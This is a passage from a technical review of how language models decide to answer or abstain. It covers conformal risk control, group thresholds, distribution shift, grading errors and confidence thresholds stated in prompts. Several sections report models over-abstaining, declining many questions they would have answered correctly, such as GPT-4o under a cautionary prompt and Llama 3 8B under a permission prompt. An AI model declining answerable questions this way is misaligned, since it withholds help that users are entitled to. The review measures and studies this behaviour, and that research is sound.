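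Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers, with δ set to 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the threshold for a 2% target error rate accepted about 1,005 of the 5,000 images used to choose it. The classifier got 12 of these wrong, an error rate of 1.19%, compared with 1.87% on accepted fresh images. At targets of 5% and above, where the thresholds accepted more than 2,000 images, the two rates differed by less than 0.7 percentage points, in either direction.

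Every error rate on fresh images in the CIFAR-100 test was below its target, but the upper bounds that Geifman and El-Yaniv report look too low. They give a bound of 1.97% for 12 errors in 1,005 answers, but their equation gives about 3% at the stated confidence. These images were therefore too few to guarantee a 2% error rate at that confidence.

### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid the problem of many thresholds by limiting the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. This share, called generalised risk, never rises as the threshold becomes stricter.

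Their method comes from conformal prediction, a family of techniques for drawing guarantees from held-out data without assuming a particular probability distribution. For n calibration questions (the usual term in this work for the selection set), let W be the number the system answers wrongly at a given threshold. The operator takes the lowest threshold at which

(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the system will answer the next question wrongly. With 999 calibration questions and a 5% target, the system may give up to 49 wrong answers.

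The resulting guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers given (the selective risk). A system that answers 5% of questions, all wrongly, meets a 5% limit. Selective risk can be as high as the limit α divided by coverage, so with a 5% limit and 50% coverage, up to 10% of the answers may be wrong. This limit suits an operator who wants to cap the total number of false statements reaching users, but a user who has just received an answer needs to know the selective risk.

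The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. If many operators each drew their own calibration questions, their average rate of wrong answers would be at most 5%, but some operators would exceed 5%. From this guarantee alone, a single operator can be 90% confident only that their own rate is below 50%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also tested bounds that hold with high probability for a single calibration set.

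In the experiments, Gemini Pro answered questions from TriviaQA and from Temporal Sequences, which asks when someone could have gone somewhere, given a list of sightings. One confidence score was the number of further sampled answers, out of ten, that agreed with the original, and another was the answer's log-probability. The table gives average results on Temporal Sequences with a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

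| Confidence score | Questions declined | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Log-probability | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

Both systems met the 10% limit, yet more than 10% of the answers selected by log-probability were wrong. The system using log-probability also declined about twice as many questions, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues attribute to the long answers in this dataset. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores performed about equally well. When the calibration set was small and the threshold was chosen from the observed error, with no allowance for chance, the error rate sometimes exceeded the target.

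### CIC and the cost of a strict target

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents CIC, a more recent method that limits selective risk itself. CIC fixes K thresholds in advance, calculates an upper bound on the risk at each one at level δ/K, and chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. If none does, CIC reports that the target is unattainable. The guarantee holds only if the model and its settings stay the same and future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

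Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten sampled answers as the confidence score. They split each dataset into calibration and test halves in 100 different ways. The table shows coverage on TriviaQA with the exact binomial bound, averaged over the splits in which CIC found a threshold.

| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Coverage at 5% target | Splits with no threshold at 5% | Coverage at 10% target |
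|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 4 | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 0 | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 0 | 99.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B makes more errors than Qwen2.5-14B when both answer every question, but it can answer more questions while meeting the 5% target. The choice of bound also matters, since with Hoeffding's formula six of the seven models had no acceptable threshold at 5% in any of the 100 splits.

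The experiments don't quite match the theorem, which divides δ among the preset thresholds. The published algorithm instead tries every confidence score in the calibration set as a threshold, each at the full δ, and keeps the most permissive one that passes. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but the argument for using the full δ depends on stopping at the first failure, and their algorithm doesn't stop there.

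Average test errors were below the target in nearly all cases, but errors on individual splits could still exceed it. For Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, the average error at a 10% target was 9.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across splits. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about one split in eight was above 10%, though some of those would be above it only because of which questions happened to be in the test set.

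A guarantee of this kind also counts finding no threshold as a success. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, CIC found a threshold at the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%. When a target is barely attainable, the calibration sets that pass are disproportionately those that happen to contain unusually few errors. An operator who finds a threshold only after trying several new calibration sets should not rely on it.

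### Fixing the share of questions answered

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold from the share of questions the operator wants answered. If that share is 60%, the method picks a threshold that about 60% of the calibration answers pass. On average over calibration sets, the share of future questions answered is then at least 60% and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration answers.

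They then derive a lower bound on accuracy among the answers given, using Bayes' rule:

P(right, given answered) = P(answered, given right) × P(right) / P(answered).

The calibration data give a lower limit for the first factor and an upper limit for P(answered). For P(right), Xu and colleagues use the share of calibration answers that were right. They treat this estimate as the model's exact accuracy, so the formula understates the uncertainty.

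In the invented set of 100 questions, the model gets 72 right, and a threshold that accepts 60 answers keeps 54 of the correct ones. Ignoring ties between scores, the formula gives a lower bound on accuracy of about 88%, just under the observed 90%. The exact binomial bound is about 81% at 95% confidence. Part of the difference arises because Xu and colleagues guarantee an average, but their formula also ignores the standard error of the 72%, which is about 4.5 points with 100 questions.

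Xu and colleagues also propose a new confidence score. It measures how strongly the model's feed-forward layers, where much of its factual knowledge seems to be stored, change the internal representation of an answer. A classifier combines these measurements with token probability. They tested the score on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets. With Gemma-3-4B, its AUROC was 0.86 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.70 for the next best score, but on CommonsenseQA the lead was only 0.72 to 0.71. The classifier learns from graded answers, which most of the rival scores don't use. Averaged over the datasets, 75% of the answers given were right, but the method doesn't guarantee that level.

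### Groups with more errors than average

A system can meet a limit on average error and still have a high error rate on a small group of questions. Suppose it gives 900 answers about common subjects, 3% of them wrong, and 100 answers about a rare subject, 23% of them wrong. Overall, 5% of its answers are wrong, so it meets a 5% limit, but people who ask about the rare subject get wrong answers at nearly five times that rate.

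In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set separate thresholds for groups arranged in a tree. The top level contains all questions, the next divides them by subject, and the lowest divides each subject by difficulty. The system first tries the threshold for the question's most specific group. If the answer doesn't pass, or the group had too little data to certify a threshold, the system tries the next level up. The questions that reach a higher level are harder than average, so Salem and colleagues set each higher threshold using only the calibration questions that the lower levels left unanswered.

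Dividing δ by the number of groups allows all the limits to hold at once, but it makes small groups harder to certify. With five groups and a 10% target, each group needs 44 error-free answers instead of 29.

The main test used ARC-Challenge with a 10% target. Each of 500 random splits used half of the 1,172 questions for calibration and the other half for testing.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Trials above 10% error | Coverage, group thresholds | Trials above 10% error |
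|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, more than the 5% that δ allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but an exact bound should already account for its size. A likelier cause is that they tried 100 thresholds without correcting for how many they tried. Random variation in the test questions would also put some trials over the target. The group method divides δ by the number of groups but not by the number of thresholds tried in each, so it has the same problem.

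Group thresholds eliminated the excess errors for Qwen and Llama, but the system answered far fewer questions. To separate the effect of grouping from that of answering less, Salem and colleagues tuned a single threshold to give the same coverage as the group method. For Qwen, the error rate at the difficulty level that fared worst exceeded 10% in 1.0% of trials with either method. For Llama, it did so in 2.0% of trials with the single threshold and 2.2% with group thresholds. The protection therefore came almost entirely from answering less. Group thresholds are still useful in practice because they find a safe coverage level automatically, whereas the single threshold could only be matched to that level after the group method had found it.

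Applying the same error limit to every group doesn't ensure that the system answers the same share of each group's questions. A group whose questions are harder for the model will get more abstentions, and a group that gets no answers at all will meet the limit because it has no errors. An operator should therefore check coverage as well as selective risk in every group.

### When users ask different questions

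All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the calibration questions. Kamath and colleagues gave an early demonstration of what happens when they don't, by training BERT on questions about Wikipedia passages and testing it on an even mixture of those and questions from another dataset. When the model gave an answer 60% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. A threshold chosen on familiar questions would therefore let through many more errors than expected.

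Declining every unfamiliar question would discard correct answers, because the model answered 40% to 48% of the questions correctly on four of the five other datasets. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to predict whether an answer was right, using the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on familiar questions and on unfamiliar ones from a third dataset.

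This classifier produced the gain in coverage reported earlier. At 80% accuracy, a classifier trained only on familiar questions achieved about 70% of that gain, so most of the gain didn't depend on training with unfamiliar questions. The coverage figures use the best threshold for each test set, chosen after seeing the results. They show that the classifier ranked the answers better, but not that a threshold chosen in advance would have met the target accuracy.

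Even a change in the proportion of hard questions can invalidate a guarantee. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard and only 17% were easy. They first defined difficulty by the model's own confidence score. This might have exaggerated the effect, so they repeated the test using another model's score. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded the 10% target.

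| Model | Same mixture | More hard questions | More hard questions, by another model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

Separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels reduced the values in the last column to 2%, 2% and 7%. They help when only the proportions of the levels change, because each threshold stays valid, but not when the questions within a level change too.

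The main improvement since Kamath and colleagues' work is a better idea of how many new labels are needed to repair a threshold. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro's academic questions and applied it to ARC-Challenge's science questions, where coverage was 28.8%. Reweighting the MMLU-Pro questions to resemble those in ARC-Challenge raised coverage to about 38%. Recalibrating on 25 ARC-Challenge questions gave no coverage, because 25 are too few to certify a 10% error rate. Coverage was 27.7% with 50 questions, 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500, which is about the level reached with full calibration on ARC-Challenge.

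Thresholds themselves still transfer poorly. For Qwen and Gemma, the threshold set on MMLU-Pro allowed no answers on ARC-Challenge. Between two open-ended trivia datasets, no strategy allowed any answers, even with 500 questions from the new dataset. A threshold can also fail by allowing too many answers. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, with difficulty again defined by another model, 23.3% of its answers were wrong; the target was 10%.

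### When the model or the prompt changes

A threshold applies to one model with one prompt. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt and then asked the model to reason step by step. With the old threshold, 20.3% of its answers were wrong, about twice the 10% limit. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67.4% to 36.0%. Rewording the prompt in formal academic language had almost no effect, so an operator can't tell from the size of an edit whether the old threshold will still keep the error rate within the limit.

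An update to the model can change its scores in the same way. Salem and colleagues studied one kind of change, storing the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. They recalibrated at each precision, and average selective risk stayed below 10%. But Gemma's coverage fell from 29.4% at 16 bits to 5.8% at 4 bits, while its accuracy fell by less than 4 points. They recommend recalibrating whenever the precision changes. An operator whose model is hosted and updated by another company needs a fixed version or a regular test on fresh graded questions.

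### When the grades are wrong

The bounds apply to the error rate as measured by the grader. If the grader marks some wrong answers as right, the true error rate is higher. For example, if it passed half of all wrong answers, a certified limit of 5% would mean a true limit of about 10%.

Automatic grading can be very inaccurate when answers are long. For Temporal Sequences, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 graded answers by hand. The F1 score, a common measure of word overlap, misjudged 45 of them, and a second overlap measure misjudged 13. They then had the language model compare each answer with the correct one, and set the pass mark so that only 4 of the 100 judgments were wrong. By their calculation, the true error rate could still be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one. The stricter of their two targets was 5%, so a model that measured as meeting it could have a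 true error rate of 10%.

Graders also mark right answers as wrong. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident trivia answers that had been marked wrong and found that 62% were either acceptable alternatives to the answer key or differed from it only in where the quoted passage began or ended. These grading mistakes make the system decline more often than it needs to.

Random grading mistakes usually make the error rate look higher than it is, because most accepted answers are right and so more right answers get marked wrong than the reverse. With a true error rate of 5%, reversing 5% of the grades at random produces an apparent rate of 9.5%. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5% of the calibration grades for Qwen3-4B, its coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%. With 10% reversed, coverage fell to 8.5%. The error rate did not exceed the target in any trial at either level. These results apply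 only to random mistakes. A grader that consistently accepts fluent wrong answers would make the error rate look lower than it is, and the chosen threshold could then let through more errors than the target allows.

### Targets that leave almost nothing to answer

A system can meet any error limit by declining every question. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B both got more than 56% of the questions wrong, and with a 10% error target, Salem and colleagues' method made them decline every question.

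Coverage can be low because the confidence score can't isolate a sufficiently accurate group of answers, or because the operator has graded too few questions to show that such a group exists. The observed error rate helps distinguish these cases. If a threshold accepts 60 answers and one is wrong, the observed risk is 1.7%, but the 95% upper bound is nearly 8%, so the threshold fails a 5% target. It would pass with one error in 93 accepted answers, so grading more questions is worthwhile. If 6 of the 60 are wrong, more grading is unlikely to help, and the operator needs a better model or confidence score, or has to accept a higher error rate.

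## The model's own threshold and thresholds stated in the prompt

The methods in the previous section keep the threshold outside the model, in a program that withholds low-scoring answers. Most people use language models without such a program, so the model itself either answers or says it doesn't know, and its behaviour implies a threshold that nobody chose explicitly. An operator can try to move that threshold by stating a confidence level or a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, which requires no training or access to the model's probabilities.

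### Forced answers and free abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, measures this implied threshold in four phases. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, one of them correct. In phase 1, four models had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it by temperature scaling on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

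Phase 2 repeated the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." The last column of the table is calculated from the others and is approximate because the models sometimes changed their answers between phases.

| Model | Correct when forced | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Declined questions it would have got right |
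|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 60% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 59% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 50% |

By declining some questions, GPT-4o lost about 34 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 23 wrong ones. With an error penalty (L) of 1, this lowered its net score from 27.4 to 16.6, so it abstained far too much. The same abstentions would have left its score unchanged at a penalty of about 1.5. With L = 3, they would have raised it from −45.2 to −10.2, but declining every question would have scored even higher.

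GPT-4o was also poor at choosing which questions to decline. It was right on 69% of the questions it answered and would have been right on about 60% of those it declined. It gave 30.0 correct answers per 100 questions, and would have given 27.6 if it had declined the same number at random.

### Wording and the option to decline

Much of this caution came from the prompt. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o declined 72.2% of SimpleQA questions with a cautionary prompt and 34.6% with a neutral one. In all eight test conditions, and with both prompts, models declined more often when they would have been wrong than when they would have been right. The wording therefore changed how often the models abstained, but they could still pick out some of their errors.

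Models also respond differently to the same wording. Kumaran and colleagues tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it declined to answer only 4% of the questions in phase 2.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of offering an option to decline from the effect of missing information. They used multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and from AMBOSS, a collection of clinical reasoning questions. Each question had four versions: the original, one with an added option to decline, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed key details, and one with both changes. To measure uncertainty, they used conformal prediction to build a list of options that should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, with a longer list meaning more uncertainty.

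Adding the option to decline lengthened the lists much more than removing the key details did. The two changes together had the largest effect on both uncertainty and abstention. GPT-4.1 was an exception, as the option to decline did not always make it less certain. Giving the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step barely changed how often they declined.

The comparison somewhat favours the extra option, because a question with one more choice allows a longer list. A model also can't select an option to decline if the question doesn't have one. Even so, removing facts a doctor would need made worryingly little difference. A medical system that always has to pick a diagnosis will pick one even when the case is incomplete, and its probabilities may give little sign that facts are missing.

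### Estimating the implicit threshold

Kumaran and colleagues estimated each model's threshold in phase 2 with logistic regression. In its simplest form, the probability of declining is

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence)),

where confidence comes from phase 1 and b is negative. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model declines half the time, which is −a/b.

For GPT-4o, the fitted values a = 2.746 and b = −4.871 give a threshold of 56%, but the paper's main text gives about 77%. The higher figure matches the paper's larger regression, which also includes question difficulty and other properties, when those properties have their average values. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which other variables the regression includes. The published thresholds for the other models are 38% for Gemma, 67.5% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek. By the break-even rule, these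 correspond to error penalties of about 0.6, 2.1 and 2.9, so the same prompt produced very different levels of caution.

None of the thresholds is sharp. Based on its fitted slope, GPT-4o still declines about 38% of the time when its confidence is 10 points above the threshold, and answers about 38% of the time when its confidence is 10 points below.

Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily Wikipedia searches found related text, but it left most of the variation unexplained. Adding the confidence each model stated when asked in a separate step improved the prediction for all four models, even though stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* also found that stated confidence was more closely related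 to abstention than to correctness. This may partly explain why the models declined so many questions they could answer.

### Changing the decision inside the network

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other. In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed Gemma's internal activations while it answered 500 questions:

1. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to declining, and 25 on which the preference was weak. It had answered all 50 correctly.
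2. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other.
3. They added the difference to the activations on new questions to raise confidence, or subtracted it to lower confidence.

At the strongest settings, Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions when its confidence was lowered and 7.0% when it was raised, compared with about 28% without the intervention. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, and about half of the additional answers were correct. The intervention worked much like a change of threshold and did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

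The researchers calculated that 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability from declining to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemma always gave its most probable option, so a shift in probability between answering and declining is nearly the same thing as the decision. The researchers had also selected the original 50 questions partly by the model's probability of declining. The experiment shows that a direction in the network controls abstention, but it is less clear that this direction represents only confidence in the answer.

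Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. From each model's scores for the first token of its reply, they took the highest score among tokens that begin a reply such as "I don't know" and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

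The researchers then attached an adjustable gate to each attention head (a part that moves information between words) and each feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and declining on the rest, while a second pressure pushed every gate open or closed. The parts whose gates withstood this second pressure made up a median of 5% of all parts. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favoured declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. On average, the difference between the two still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

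A small classifier trained on the activity of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default, and wrongly declined 2.5 times less often. The activity therefore contained useful information that the models' default responses didn't reflect. But Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a question could be answered at all, and a model may behave differently when a question has an answer that the model can't supply.

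### Telling the model its threshold

In phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues told the models what threshold to use. The prompt asked the model to silently estimate the probability that its answer was right, answer if this was above T%, and otherwise choose the option to decline. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

All four models declined more often as the instructed threshold, T, rose. The researchers added T to the regression and calculated the value of T at which a model with 80% confidence declines half the time. If the model followed the instruction exactly, that value would be 80%. A lower value means the model declines too readily.

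| Model | Published estimate | Estimate for a question of average difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | about 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | about 62% |
| Qwen 80B | 67.1% | about 70% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 75.7% | about 96% |

The published estimates set the difficulty term to zero, which corresponds to a question that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 attempts. The last column uses the published coefficients with average difficulty instead. The change matters most for DeepSeek, which the paper describes as close to the ideal. At average difficulty, DeepSeek answers too readily, while the other three models decline too readily.

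The rate at which GPT-4o declines also changes gradually with the threshold T stated in the prompt. According to the fitted curve, when GPT-4o is 80% confident, it declines about 18% of the time at T = 0, 53% at T = 50 and 80% at T = 90. The correct rates would be 0%, 0% and 100%. At 60% confidence and T = 50, it should answer, but it declines more than 75% of the time.

For each 10-point increase in T, GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 points. An operator who wrote "90%" into this prompt would not get answers that were right 90% of the time.

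Two features of the experiment may have affected these results. First, the prompt described declining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which is worth more than a plain "I don't know" and could justify extra caution. Second, the analysis used the researchers' confidence score, which may differ from the estimate the model was supposed to make silently. A model could follow the rule and still seem to break it if its own estimate was poor.

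The exact wording of the prompt mattered here too. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of the questions until T reached 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions at T = 100. They used the paraphrase that led Gemma to decline every question, so Gemma's results come from a prompt selected for its effect.

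### Open rubrics

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of stated thresholds on recent models. It is the *Nature* version of the paper that proposed open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question. For a test graded by net score, the added text would say that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct". For a test with no penalty for wrong answers, it would tell the model to make its best guess.

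The researchers described the rule as a reward for declining. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being right is above t. A penalty of L = t / (1 − t) for wrong answers sets the same threshold, but the reward gives the model that threshold directly. They used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

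Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a consistency check. In the check, a model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it declines.

When the prompt stated no rubric, the check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 and the other three models' accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, although the published scores imply that it cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28 per 100 questions to 9. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty, the check raised Gemini's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73 and the others' by 1 or 2 points.

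The check differed between the two cases. Declining is pointless without a penalty for wrong answers, so at t = 0 the researchers changed the second step to have the model pick the better of its two answers. This is a sensible use of the stated rule, but it largely explains why accuracy did not fall.

The scores at L = 1 give a cleaner comparison. They can range from −1 to 1.

| Model | Unstated rubric | Unstated, with check | Stated rubric | Stated, with check |
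|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule improved every model's score, by as much as 0.20 for Grok 4. The check alone helped Gemini and GPT-5 more than the stated rule alone did, and it helped Grok and Claude about as much. Using both gave the best results.

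Telling a cautious model that there is no penalty for wrong answers can also get it to give answers it would otherwise withhold. Without the check, this raised Claude's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46. It similarly made GPT-5-mini guess in the comparison with o4-mini.

With one exception, the models declined more often each time the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the check, fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right at L = 3 and fewer than 90% at L = 9, so all four scored below zero at both settings and would have done better by declining every question. A model that answered only when its chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold would have an expected score of at least zero, however few questions it could answer correctly.

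### Whether users would ever state a threshold

People who ask a chatbot a question seldom say how sure it should be before it answers. A model could therefore do well on open rubrics and still choose a bad threshold in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede this and accept that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use. They add that if the scoring reflected the harm in each case, such tests could measure whether a model recognises how serious an error would be, which open rubrics can't.

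Defenders of stated thresholds argue that without a stated rule, a model has to infer what the test rewards, and accuracy scores then favour models that always guess. When the rule is stated, a model can guess in an exam and hold back in conversation, as students do. They also point out that the harm of an error is difficult to assess, so a test that relied on an unstated estimate of that harm would build in a disputed judgment.

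This is a good argument for using open rubrics to remove a bad incentive. It doesn't show that a model trained or selected on them would behave well when no threshold is stated, and the experiment didn't test that. This matters less for businesses, because an operator can put a threshold in the instructions that precede every conversation. A hospital or a bank knows more about the consequences of errors than its users are likely to write in a question. Such an operator mainly needs to know whether the model's answers meet the threshold.

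### I-CALM

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to make stated payoffs work better by also asking the model for a numerical confidence with its answer and adding five principles to the prompt, including to tell the truth and not to make assumptions without evidence. In the main version, the prompt announces 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has an expected value of 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 70%.

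When the model declined, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether abstaining had avoided an error or withheld a correct answer. The table gives results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. "Permission" means a prompt that only asks the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The average payoff is calculated from the published rates using the announced points.

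| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Answers that were right | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain | 97% | 46.7% | −0.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | Permission | 29.0% | 78.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 64.5% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain | 99.9% | 55.6% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission | 70.4% | 67.5% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 67.8% | 0.37 |
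| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 96.3% | 31.7% | −0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission | 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 48.5% | 0.21 |

I-CALM greatly reduced errors compared with the plain prompt, and it did not make Llama decline nearly every question, as simple permission to abstain had. Abstentions under I-CALM were also better targeted than random ones would be. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right.

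None of the three models met the 70% threshold. If each answer had at least a 70% chance of being right, average accuracy would be at least 70%, but it was between 48.5% and 67.8%. Under the announced scoring, all three did worse than a system that declined every question, which would earn 0.40. Zong and colleagues describe the permission prompt as causing severe over-abstention, and it did make GPT-5 mini withhold 53% of its correct answers. But for GPT-5 mini, that prompt earned the highest payoff in the table. Whether the model abstained too much depends on the value of declining, and a reward of 0.4 makes declining quite valuable.

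The researchers also compared I-CALM with a threshold on the model's stated confidence, set to give the same coverage. They measured the share of errors withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld, and reported that this was 28.7% higher with I-CALM on average. Most of that gain came from Llama, for which the measure was 78% higher. It was 16% higher for Gemini and 8% lower for GPT-5 mini.

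For GPT-5 mini, removing only the payoffs from the prompt raised coverage from 56% to 76% and the share of wrong answers from 36% to 43%. Removing only the principles instead raised coverage to 68% and the share of wrong answers to 42%. Removing only the request for a confidence number lowered coverage to 25%. In 14 of 15 further combinations of model and dataset, the full prompt separated errors from correct answers better than simpler versions did.

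GPT-5 mini's response to extreme point values suggests that it didn't calculate a threshold from them. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 points implies a confidence threshold above 99%, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for declining to 40 points cut that share to 28.5%, but the model still gave about two thirds of the correct answers it could have given, even though declining earned 40 times as many points as a correct answer.

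### Applying the threshold outside the model

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to penalties. They told ten models that a wrong answer would lose between 0.1 and 100 points and that declining would lose none. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a set of school mathematics problems. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was high enough that declining most questions would have scored better. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, and telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

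These results seem to contradict the clear effects that Kumaran and colleagues and Kalai and colleagues found. The difference may be due to wording. Those two experiments gave the threshold as a percentage or as a reward for declining, while Wang and colleagues gave a penalty that the model had to convert into a threshold. GPT-5 mini's lack of response to a 100-point penalty in the I-CALM tests fits this explanation. But Kalai and colleagues report that penalties worked about as well as rewards in a small additional test. The models and questions also differed, so the cause remains uncertain.

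Wang and colleagues then had a program decide whether each model should answer. The program compared the model's stated confidence with L / (1 + L) and withheld the answer if the confidence was lower. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. The scores below are scaled so that results for different penalties can be averaged, and a model that declined every question would score zero.

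| Model | Model decides | Program applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The stated confidence thus contained information that the models hadn't used. All ten models still scored below zero, because their confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with an expected calibration error of about 50 percentage points. A program that relies on such numbers without correcting them will accept many wrong answers.

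Instructions in the prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. A cautionary sentence doubled GPT-4o's rate of declining, and a stated rule improved the scores of all four models in the open-rubric experiment. But the threshold stated in the prompt poorly predicts the accuracy an operator will get. GPT-4o and Gemma declined well before the threshold required it, while the models in the open-rubric and I-CALM tests gave too many answers that fell short of it.

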